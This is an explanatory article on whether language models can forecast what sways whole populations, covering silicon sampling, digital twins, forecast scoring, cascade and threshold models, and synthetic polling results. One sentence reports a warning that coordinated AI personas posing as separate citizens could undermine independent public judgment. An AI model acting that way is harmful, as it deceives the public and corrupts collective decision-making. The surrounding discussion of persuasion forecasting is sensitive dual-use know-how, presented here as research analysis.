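# Can AI Model What Sways Whole Societies? Population-Level Susceptibility and Collective Epistemics

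## What does it mean to model a society's susceptibility?

Population-level susceptibility is how far a given message, event or campaign would shift the beliefs or behaviour of a whole population rather than one person. Political parties, advertisers, public health agencies and propagandists all have reasons to estimate it, and they have traditionally used polls, focus groups and experiments. In the 2020s researchers began trying a cheaper method. They prompt a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer as members of the public would, and treat its answers as a forecast of what the public would say. If that works well enough, anyone with access to a good model could test a message on a simulated population before releasing it.

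Such a forecaster would mainly look for triggers and fault lines. A trigger is a message or event, such as a leaked recording or a bank failure, that shifts the beliefs or actions of many people at once. A fault line is an issue or identity that splits a population into groups with different beliefs, and other disagreements follow the same split. Religion is a fault line in some countries but barely matters politically in others.

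### Populations and persons

Much of the worry about AI and persuasion concerns profiling, in which a system learns one person's history and uses it to work out what will persuade them. Modelling a population is a different task, and a model can be good at either one while failing at the other. Suppose 100 people vote in a referendum, 48 for and 52 against, and two models each predict how every person will vote.

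| | Votes for | Individuals predicted correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 48 | | Fails |
| Model A | 48 | 4 | Fails |
| Model B | 52 | 96 | Passes |

Suppose two models predict how 100 people will vote in a referendum in which 48 support the proposal and 52 oppose it. Model A misclassifies all 48 supporters and 48 of the opponents, so its errors cancel out and it predicts the correct totals. Model B misclassifies only four people, but all four are opponents, so it predicts the wrong winner. Model B would still be more useful to a canvasser deciding which doors to knock on, though Model A is better for forecasting the result.

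The numbers in this example are made up, but the mechanism is common. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) explains that errors specific to individuals cancel out in a country's mean, so a model can estimate that mean well using group-level patterns that don't help predict any one person. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, however many people the model covers.

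The epidemiology paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) distinguishes the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its rate in a population. If everyone has the same exposure, comparing sick people with healthy people can identify only markers of susceptibility, not the effect of the exposure. The same applies to beliefs. In a country where every household watches the same state broadcaster, comparing citizens with one another would show who is more credulous but would miss the broadcaster's influence. To detect that influence, a researcher would need to compare the population with that of another country or an earlier decade.

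Researchers can also measure a message's average effect by comparing two large, similar groups, one that saw the message and one that did not. They cannot observe its effect on one person at one moment, because that person either saw the message or did not. Even a small average effect can matter. In the referendum above, a message that changes the minds of three opponents and leaves the other 97 people unchanged turns defeat into a 51 to 49 win.

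### Four abilities

"Modelling what sways a society" runs together four abilities, which need separate tests.

**Describing what people believe.** The model estimates the topline (the result for the whole population), the breakdown by group, and the spread of answers. Researchers can check these estimates against a well-run survey of real people.

**Finding a society's fault lines** requires knowing which opinions go together, which the overall results for each question don't show. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 want stricter gun laws and 50 want more immigration. If these are the same 50 people, the society has two camps that disagree on both questions. If the two opinions are unrelated, 25 people hold each of the four possible combinations, and everyone shares at least one opinion with three quarters of the country. A poll that reported each question separately would give the same results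 in both societies. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) argues more generally that a simulated population can match the human answers to every question and still consist of respondents whose combinations of answers no real person holds. The paper addresses this by treating each respondent's full set of answers as one point and measuring how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one.

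**Predicting which messages change minds.** The quantity of interest is the treatment effect, which is the mean outcome with a message minus the mean outcome without it:

treatment effect = mean(outcome with message) − mean(outcome without message)

Experimenters randomly assign people to see a message or not, so that on average the groups differ only in the message. If 43% of those who saw it support a policy and 40% of the others do, the estimated treatment effect is 3 percentage points. The subgroup effect is the same difference within one group, such as people under 30. Subgroup effects can cancel out in the average. If half the population lives in cities and half in the countryside, a message that raises support by 6 points in the cities and lowers it by 6 points in the countryside has a treatment effect of zero. A campaign that looked only at the average would call the message harmless,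 even though it opened a 12-point gap between the two groups.

In this test, a language model stands in for the participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure. The researcher gives the model background characteristics and a description of one experimental condition, then asks how a person with those characteristics would respond. The researcher repeats this for many invented people in each condition and subtracts one condition's average response from the other's to get a predicted treatment effect.

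**Predicting how changes spread.** The subtraction above assumes that a person's answer depends only on whether that person saw the message. This is a fair assumption in a survey experiment, where strangers answer alone, but it is false in a society, where people repeat what they heard, argue about it and watch what their neighbours do. Suppose a message directly converts 2% of a population, and every convert, including later ones, converts half a person on average. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which approaches 4%. If each convert instead converts 0.8 of a person, the total approaches 10%. So even with an excellent estimate of the message's direct effect, a modest error in how many people each convert persuades can make the predicted total badly wrong, and experiments on isolated respondents provide no information about that number.

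A model's success at describing a population is weak evidence that it can predict how that population will react to new events. The model could describe a country well because its training text included the country's published polls, but no text contains the country's reaction to a future event.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose experimenters have measured the effects of four messages, in percentage points, and two models predict those effects. The Inflating model predicts three times the measured effect for every message. The Shuffling model gets the sizes about right but swaps the order of messages ranked next to each other.

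| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Inflating model | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Shuffling model | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and outcomes follow a straight line. It is positive when higher predictions go with higher outcomes. Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives large misses extra weight. For example, four misses of 1 point each give a value of 1 on both error measures, while three perfect predictions and one miss of 4 points give a mean absolute error of 1 but a root-mean-square error of 2. Both measures are in the same units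 as the data. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither is inherently better because the right choice depends on how the errors are distributed.

The Inflating model has a perfect correlation but misses by 5 points on average, more than the largest real effect in the table. Tripling every prediction or adding ten to it doesn't change the correlation, so Wang also reports Lin's concordance coefficient, a related measure that is high only when the levels match too. The economist Steve Bickley says a tool may correctly predict which of two messages will beat the other and still be unreliable about whether the difference is tiny or transformative.

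Which failing matters depends on the user. Someone who has decided to run a campaign and wants the best of four messages needs only their ranking, and the Inflating model ranks the right one first, while the Shuffling model wrongly puts Message 3 there. Someone deciding whether the campaign is worth its cost, or whether an opponent's campaign is worth worrying about, needs to know the size of the effect, and the Inflating model would mislead them by overstating it.

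It also matters what the correlation is calculated across. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of models built to imitate particular people, distinguishes correlation across questions for each participant from correlation across participants for each question. The two can differ greatly. Almost everybody agrees more strongly that children should learn to read than that taxes should double, so a model that gave every person the same average answers would score well across questions even though it couldn't tell one person from another.

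A good score on any of these measures means little if the outcomes were in the model's training data. An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that were not. Such tests are harder to arrange for language models than for older statistical models, because language models are trained on much of the published literature. Hullman and colleagues list memorisation among the main threats to studies that treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable. They also distinguish predicting the responses of new participants in a familiar experiment from the harder task of predicting the results of a new experiment. Foreseeing a trigger is closer to the harder task. The cleanest tests use results that became public only after the model's training data ended.

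### Why text might carry a population's attitudes

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is probable and "bananas" is not. After "Can you eat", the reverse is true. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare these models to market prices and election results, which compress what many people want or know into a usable form but lose most of the detail.

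The case for attitudes extends the bananas example. People who write about politics often reveal who they are, either directly or through their vocabulary and preoccupations. To predict their text well, a model has to continue "I am a retired coal miner and I think the carbon tax is" differently from the same sentence about a graduate student, and its continuations have to occur in roughly the proportions in which miners and students write them. Argyle and colleagues call the match between a model's patterns and those of real groups algorithmic fidelity. They add that a model with this fidelity cannot necessarily simulate a specific individual.

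An obvious objection is that people who write online are not a fair sample of anyone. Argyle and colleagues answer it with a correction that pollsters would recognise. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The model supplies the first factor, how people of each background vote, and a census or a good survey supplies the second, how common each background is. Say the model gives 60% support for a policy among the young and 30% among the old. If the young wrote 70% of the text, the uncorrected estimate is 51%. If they make up only 40% of the electorate, the corrected one is 42%, and the predicted majority disappears.

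A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. Silicon sampling estimates public opinion from many synthetic respondents instead of people, and researchers disagree about how accurate it is. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or records. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin lossy by design, since no set of inputs fully captures a person.

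The correction fixes the mix of people in the sample but not the opinions the model attributes to them, which could be wrong for several reasons. Miners who post about carbon taxes may differ from miners who don't. Much of the text about a group comes from outsiders, and Wang notes that a model repeating what is said about a country can look the same as one reflecting what its residents think. Farrell and colleagues add that these systems tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. This last problem may be the most serious for predicting triggers, because many triggers are new.

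### Collective epistemics

Collective epistemics covers how a society forms, checks and corrects its shared beliefs, including beliefs about what its own members think. Courts, newspapers, elections, scientific journals, opinion polls and gossip are all part of it.

Much of this machinery works the way Model A did in the referendum. Individuals are often wrong, but in different directions, so the average of their judgments can be better than most of the individual judgments. This requires people to reach their views somewhat independently. A map of a society's triggers would show where one push could move many people the same way at once, and errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that coordinated AI personas posing as separate citizens could undermine that independence.

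A model can also do damage unintentionally. People act on summaries of their society and give less attention to whatever those summaries leave out. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building up. A government or newspaper that treated simulated opinion as real opinion would similarly risk neglecting the groups the model represents worst.

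The same map has honest uses. A health ministry could learn which vaccine rumour is likely to take hold, and where, early enough to answer it. Mediators could look for questions on which two hostile camps still agree. Both uses depend on the same predictions a propagandist would want, so their accuracy matters for honest and manipulative uses alike.

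## How predictable were societies before language models?

Campaigns tried testing messages on simulated voters long before language models. The advertising man Ed Greenfield founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959. The company built a computer model of the American electorate, and its first significant contract was with John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. *Candidates, issues and strategies* (Pool, Abelson and Popkin, 1965) describes that simulation and a later one of the 1964 election.

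The researchers took old opinion polls from survey archives and sorted the respondents into 480 types by traits such as class, religion, sex and region. One type was working-class white Protestant women in northern cities. The program used each type's past votes and opinions on various issues to estimate how that type would react if Kennedy took a particular position. It then added up the estimates for each state, weighting each type by how common it was there. Silicon sampling uses the same weighted sum, but gets its estimates from a language model instead of a table of old poll answers.

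Kennedy was a Catholic, and his campaign wanted to know whether to play down his religion or attack anti-Catholic prejudice openly. According to the company's analysis, quoted in Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), Kennedy had already "lost the bulk of the votes he would lose" if the issue turned bitter. If most Protestants who objected to a Catholic president had already left, an open fight would lose him few more votes. The company also recommended a firm stand on civil rights.

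The firm's researchers later reported a correlation of about 0.82 between the simulated and actual results across 32 northern states. The simulation ranked the states well, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate vote shares. Some of its behaviour also came from choices its builders made by hand. *Election Simulation* (1965) points out that the equation for Protestant Republicans started from their votes in 1956, the year of Eisenhower's landslide, and that this biased the equation towards Kennedy's opponent, Richard Nixon.

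The election could not test the advice, because Kennedy spoke out on both religion and civil rights, and nobody saw how he would have done if he had kept quiet. He might also have spoken out without any simulation. *Before Google and Facebook* (Mnookin, 2020) recounts that *Harper's Magazine* still credited his narrow victory to a secret "People Machine" that December. The article's author was supposedly a freelancer but worked for Simulmatics.

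The historian Jill Lepore, in *IF THEN* (2020), presents the company as a forerunner of Facebook, Google and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but she considers most of the People Machine's results common sense. The company's later record was poor. According to Library Journal's review of her book, its work on the 1962 elections for the *New York Times* ended in "disorganized shambles", and Lyndon Johnson turned it down for his 1964 campaign. It closed in 1970. Its influence on how people imagined political computing seems much better supported than its influence on the 1960 vote.

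### Missing data or chance?

When a social forecast fails, the forecaster may have lacked the right data or a good enough model. Or the outcome may have depended partly on chance, in which case no data available beforehand would have been sufficient. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, separate these explanations using R², a measure of how much better a set of predictions is than guessing the average every time:

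R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

If three songs sell 10, 20 and 30 copies, guessing the average of 20 for each gives squared errors of 100, 0 and 100, which sum to 200. Predictions of 15, 20 and 25 give squared errors of 25, 0 and 25, which sum to 50. The R² of those predictions is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

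Martin and colleagues use "skill" for every stable quality that makes something succeed, including its fit with the current mood, and "luck" for the randomness left over. Imagine releasing the same song many times into identical societies. If its sales vary hardly at all, success is mostly skill. If they vary as much as sales vary between different songs, success is all luck. The share of the variation due to luck sets a ceiling:

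highest possible R² = 1 − (average variance among items of equal skill) / (total variance)

Better models and more data can raise a forecaster's score towards this ceiling, but not past it. The ceiling is hard to find because history normally runs only once.

### Lives and trends

One way to rule out a bad model is to give many teams the same data, as Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues did in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, and covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables on each, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, and the household's material hardship, eviction, job loss and participation in job training.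 The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

The best of 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the submissions. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or a close proxy, when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to predict poorly for the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes.

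So a better algorithm would probably not have improved the predictions much, though different data might have. The organisers left out genetic and geographic information for privacy, and a family can lose its home because of something that happened after the last interview. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining error came from such gaps and how much from chance.

It also says little about whole populations, because a model that does badly on individual families can still predict the total number of evictions.

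For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked social scientists to predict 12 monthly measures of American society from May 2020 to April 2021, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party and several measures of racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and submitted 359 forecasts. A second tournament six months later, with newer data, drew 120 teams and 546 forecasts.

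The organisers compared the teams of scientists with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight line extended through past data, and a random walk, which started from recent values and added changes like those of the past. In the first tournament, the scientists did significantly better than all three methods on only one of 12 measures. In the second, they did so on five, but their errors for polarisation were about twice those of the straight line. The organisers also gave the first tournament's task to 802 members of the public. The scientists beat this group on four measures and did no better on the other eight.

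The pandemic made the year unusually hard to forecast, which reasonably explains why the teams missed the levels. It explains less well why they did worse than a straight line, which was also drawn without information about the pandemic. Teams did better when they had expertise in the subject, mixed disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. Many social measures move slowly, so a forecast can look accurate by assuming that little will change. A language model should predict next year's opinions more accurately than such a forecast before anyone treats its predictions as evidence that it understands the society.

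### Songs and tweets

History happens only once, but sociologists found a way to compare several versions of it in an experiment. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants chose without knowing what anyone else had done. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where participants could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and zero downloads.

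The researchers measured how far the worlds diverged by comparing each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song had 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 9 and 6 points, averaging 6. The average difference was larger between the social worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in the social worlds. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

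Quality still mattered, as measured by a song's popularity among the people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Knowing the population's tastes would therefore have helped a forecaster spot the likely failures, but not pick the winner.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that more information about the songs or participants could not remove this unpredictability. That is convincing for information about the participants as a group, because random assignment made the groups in each world the same except for chance differences. A forecaster who knew every individual's taste and the exact order in which they arrived might have done better, though nobody has such information about a real society. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where advertising, reviews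 and conversation add to it.

A related experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the displayed popularity of the songs for some of its 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole. Someone may therefore be able to manipulate an outcome that nobody can forecast, by faking the early choices that a forecaster would have to guess.

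Martin and colleagues looked for the same kind of limit on Twitter. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language sites, and tried to predict how many retweets each would receive. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Fewer than 3% of the tweets reached ten retweets, so the task was largely to find rare successes.

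| Information given to the model | R² on later tweets |
|---|---|
| Content and topic of the tweet | Close to 0 |
| Content, plus past success of the same link | Well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as follower count | Nearly 0.2 |
| Basic facts, plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, using only tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Adding data about a message's content to a model that already included data about the user did not appreciably improve its predictions, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the data combined. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to design a message that spreads.

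The 2015 models analysed text crudely, though, sorting tweets into 100 topics by the words in the linked page's title. A present-day language model can detect humour, anger or a timely reference, so some of what looked like luck may have been quality that the older software missed. None of the tests in this section used a large language model, so their scores don't establish limits on what such a model can do.

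Martin and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating 8 billion cascades (chains of sharing) on an artificial network of 7 million users. They gave each message a reproduction number, the average number of further people each sharer brings in. When all messages were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew that number and the first sharer could reach an R² of about 0.93. When the reproduction number averaged 0.20 and varied by just 15% between messages, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each message. This is probably because more infectious messages produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more from run to run.

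Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also made predictions much less accurate. With a reproduction number of 0.3, raising the error in estimating it from 20% to 30% of its value reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. A better reader of messages could reduce this error, but cascades that start identically would still vary. The exact limits on prediction depend on a simplified model of contagion, and R² is sensitive to a few very large cascades, so the figures are better evidence that a limit exists than they are for any particular value.

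Forecasting gets easier once a message has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) takes cascades that have reached a certain size and reports strong results in predicting whether each will outgrow the typical final size for that group. Martin and colleagues call this approach "peeking" because the forecaster has already seen part of the outcome. Peeking gives little guidance on what to write, but it could help a health agency decide which rumours to answer the next day.

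### Crowds and thresholds

Joining a riot or a strike is riskier than passing on a song or a tweet, and many people will join only if enough others go first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter calls the required number a person's threshold, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose the thresholds of 100 people in a square run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone without waiting for anyone. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

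If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the riot would end with one participant. The first person would still throw a stone, but nobody would join because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably report a riot by a radical crowd in one square and a lone troublemaker among peaceful citizens in the other, although the crowds are almost identical.

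Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition for everyone to join. For every number of participants L, from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. The second crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. Even a much more eager crowd can do nothing. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, nobody starts, because each needs one other person to join first.

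Polls measure averages best, but here an average can suggest the wrong outcome. A forecaster would need the whole distribution of thresholds, measured accurately at the one point where it has a gap. They would also need to know who can see whom, because people in a large society respond to neighbours and contacts rather than to the total number of participants. A simulated society of language-model agents could represent this network, but the agents would need realistic thresholds.

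In Granovetter's version this is a data problem, at least on paper, since anyone who knew all the thresholds could calculate the outcome exactly. Real people are less consistent. Macy and Evtushenko therefore gave each person a probability of taking part:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the current level of participation, both as percentages of the group. The parameter m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds, and lower values make their behavior more random. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter among 100 people has about a 45% chance of joining at each step, instead of none, so it no longer matters much that no one has a threshold of 1. People can also drop out again.

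Macy and Evtushenko found that this randomness made the crowd easier to predict in many cases. They drew groups of 100 from a population whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. At these values, the outcome is very sensitive to who happens to be in the group. With strict thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others failed. With slightly random behaviour, all the groups approached full participation within 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 did so in about 10 steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

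This weakens the pessimistic reading of Granovetter's example, particularly for large populations, because one missing person is unlikely to stop a movement that many people want. But randomness made other outcomes less predictable. In groups with too few people willing to start, strict thresholds reliably produced no cascade, while random action sometimes set one off. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that these accidental starts may help explain surprises like the Arab Spring. Both versions are theoretical, and Granovetter did not test his against real riots.

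### Hidden opinions

Thresholds would be hard to estimate even if people were candid, and the economist Timur Kuran argues that they often aren't. He uses the term preference falsification for when social pressure leads people to express a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private. He developed the idea partly to explain why the Iranian revolution and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

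The two crowds from Granovetter's example show how this could happen. Suppose all 100 people privately want their government gone, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. If no one has a threshold of 1, one person speaks out and 99 profess loyalty, so a poll of public positions finds 1% opposition. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 loses a job or a relative and becomes willing to speak after hearing a single dissenter. Public opposition rises from 1% to 100%, although no one else's private views or threshold changed.

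Collecting more text would not necessarily help, because a language model trained on what people write in public learns the loyalty they profess. Private conversations and pseudonymous forums may contain more honest opinions, and where they exist, a model might use them to fill in some of the missing data about what people want. People's thresholds are harder to recover even from honest text, because many who have never faced a protest probably don't know how large it would have to be before they joined.

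## Can a language model tell what a society believes?

A language model contains no table of old poll answers like the one Simulmatics used, so researchers have to get an estimate from it another way, and the result depends a good deal on the method. Suppose a researcher wants to know what retired teachers think of a tax on sugary drinks, which 60% of them actually support.

The most common method is to add up the answers of many synthetic respondents, each based on a description called a persona. One persona from Morris and Leff's work for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, is a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida who considers himself a moderate, leans Republican and voted for Donald Trump in 2024 (*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, 2026).

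Asking the model directly what percentage of retired teachers would support the tax takes less computation. Researchers can also end the prompt just before the answer and look up the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "A", for support, and "B", for oppose.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Here the examples are questions from past surveys, descriptions of the respondents, and their answers. The researcher then questions the fine-tuned model using any of the other methods.

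These methods can give very different results with the same model. If each retired teacher is slightly more likely to support the tax than to oppose it, and the model always gives the most likely answer, every persona will support the tax and the estimated support will be 100%. Token probabilities could avoid this, since the model could assign 60% to support and 40% to opposition. In practice, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that these probabilities are usually concentrated on a few answers, much more than human opinion is.

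*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tests this problem with a biased coin. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails matched the coin's odds poorly. The models did much better when they stated the odds in words or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips. A model can therefore contain usable information about how a population divides and still fail to reproduce that division one answer at a time.

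The percentages a model states can also match a society's opinions by accident. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-best match, although the prompt had not asked about any particular country. Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly across the available answers, so a model with no information about it could have scored well by giving each answer a similar percentage.

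### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues introduced the term silicon sampling and tested the idea with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They wrote descriptions of thousands of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had the model predict how each would vote. The predictions matched the actual choices about 90% of the time, according to the summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

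Votes are easy to predict because Americans usually vote for the party they support. Argyle and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they gave GPT-3 a person's answers to 11 survey questions and asked it to predict the answer to a twelfth. They checked whether the answers were related to one another as they were among real people, which does not require predicting each person's answer correctly.

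*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the token probabilities of models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers in national surveys. The models' answers matched those of some groups, including liberals, much better than others. Reweighting the sample would not fix this, because it leaves each group's simulated opinions unchanged.

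*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found two more problems with giving ChatGPT personas based on real survey respondents. The synthetic answers varied far less than the human ones, which makes a divided public look united. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, so anyone tracking a society's views over time could mistake a change in the software for a change in public opinion.

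*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a classifier could also tell sets of model-generated answers to a US census survey from real ones with very high accuracy, whichever model had produced them.

### People or percentages?

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the persona method with asking for percentages directly. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 Americans. They sorted the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, such as white conservative women. For each of the 1,680 question-group pairs, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group. In separate prompts, it estimated how the whole group's answers would divide.

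The researchers scored both methods by how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. On a scale with five answers, putting 20% of people one step too high gives a distance of 0.2 × ¼, or 0.05. The maximum is 1, when the prediction puts everyone at the wrong end of the scale. The direct estimates were closer to the human answers in 1,299 combinations, or 77.3%, and their average distance was 0.107 lower. On a five-answer scale, that is equivalent to moving 43% of the respondents one step closer to the human answers.

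The personas did badly mainly because they agreed with each other too much, in many cases giving 20 identical answers. Their agreement helped when the real group was nearly unanimous, since the direct estimates tended to overstate disagreement slightly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to personas, because the 20 simulated members of a group shared the same brief description. Members with different ages, jobs and churches would probably have disagreed more. As Gong and colleagues point out, a researcher can also ask a persona follow-up questions, or show it a political message and see whether its answer changes, which isn't possible with a table of percentages.

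The direct method's errors were easier to predict. A statistical model given only the question, the group and the form of the prompt could predict the size of the error on new questions with an R² of 0.53. The same approach could not predict the personas' errors at all. A pollster could therefore use direct estimates where they are likely to be accurate and spend money on real interviews elsewhere, for example with conservative groups, for whom the direct estimates were less accurate.

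### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes Verasight's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The company took the characteristics of 1,000 people from census records. It used statistical models based on about 15,000 of its own interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, economic outlook and news habits. From these profiles, GPT-5.4 estimated the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions. Verasight calls the results digital twins, although their political views are estimates, not a real person's recorded answers.

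The average error across all 16 questions was about 6.6 percentage points, but it varied widely.

| Question | Average error per answer option (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate to support for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran was a good use of money | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
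| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Willingness to consider a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Choices about the federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to what Verasight would expect from repeating a real poll of 1,000 people. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, so the training data contain plenty of evidence. Party, ideology and past vote also account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers to these two questions. But an estimate of Trump's approval rating is of limited use when the polling results are already public.

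Novelty doesn't fully explain the larger errors. The synthetic answers were much closer on the recent question about Iran than on DC statehood, an old proposal. In Morris and Leff's earlier study of 52 questions, which used GPT-5.2, the synthetic sample missed by only 3.8 points on interest in visiting "Trump Land", a theme park that does not exist. It missed by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, and by 30 on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. People's opinions of Trump are a good guide to whether they would visit his theme park, but reveal little about the medical care they have received. The average error was 12.1 points for questions about politics and 23.4 for those about health care.

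This explanation doesn't fit deportation well, because the issue is both familiar and highly partisan. Verasight's prompt may be partly responsible. In it, the company described deportation policy, DC statehood, budget trade-offs and third-party reform as topics that many Americans had never considered. Four of the five largest errors were on these topics. The company also told the model that "don't know" was often the most likely answer for people who paid little attention to politics. A different prompt might have produced smaller errors, so some of the gap between 2 points and 12.8 probably reflects Verasight's choices rather than the model's limits.

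### More respondents and newer models

A real poll becomes more precise as it adds respondents, because each one provides new information. Morris and colleagues increased their synthetic sample from 500 people to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The reason is in the formula for the expected squared error of a poll:

expected squared error = bias² + sampling variance

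Suppose that 50% of the public supports a policy, but each synthetic respondent has a 57% chance of supporting it. The bias is 7 points. With 500 respondents, the typical error (the root mean squared error) is about 7.3 points. With 5,000 it is about 7.0, and no sample size can bring it below 7. The margin of error that a pollster would normally report shrinks from about 4.3 points to 1.4, so the larger sample looks much more trustworthy even though its typical error is almost the same.

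Verasight averaged an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic, which would help if the two made different mistakes. The error hardly changed, which suggests that they shared many of the same biases. GPT-5.4 also did no better overall than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a briefing on current news made most of the answers worse, because the models based the personas' opinions on the national figures in it, which made the personas too similar.

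Having the model reason step by step about each persona cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Verasight's error on Trump's approval also fell, from about four points in its first study, which used GPT-4o-mini, to 2.1 with GPT-5.4. But Verasight had rebuilt the whole method in between, so the newer model may not be the reason for the improvement.

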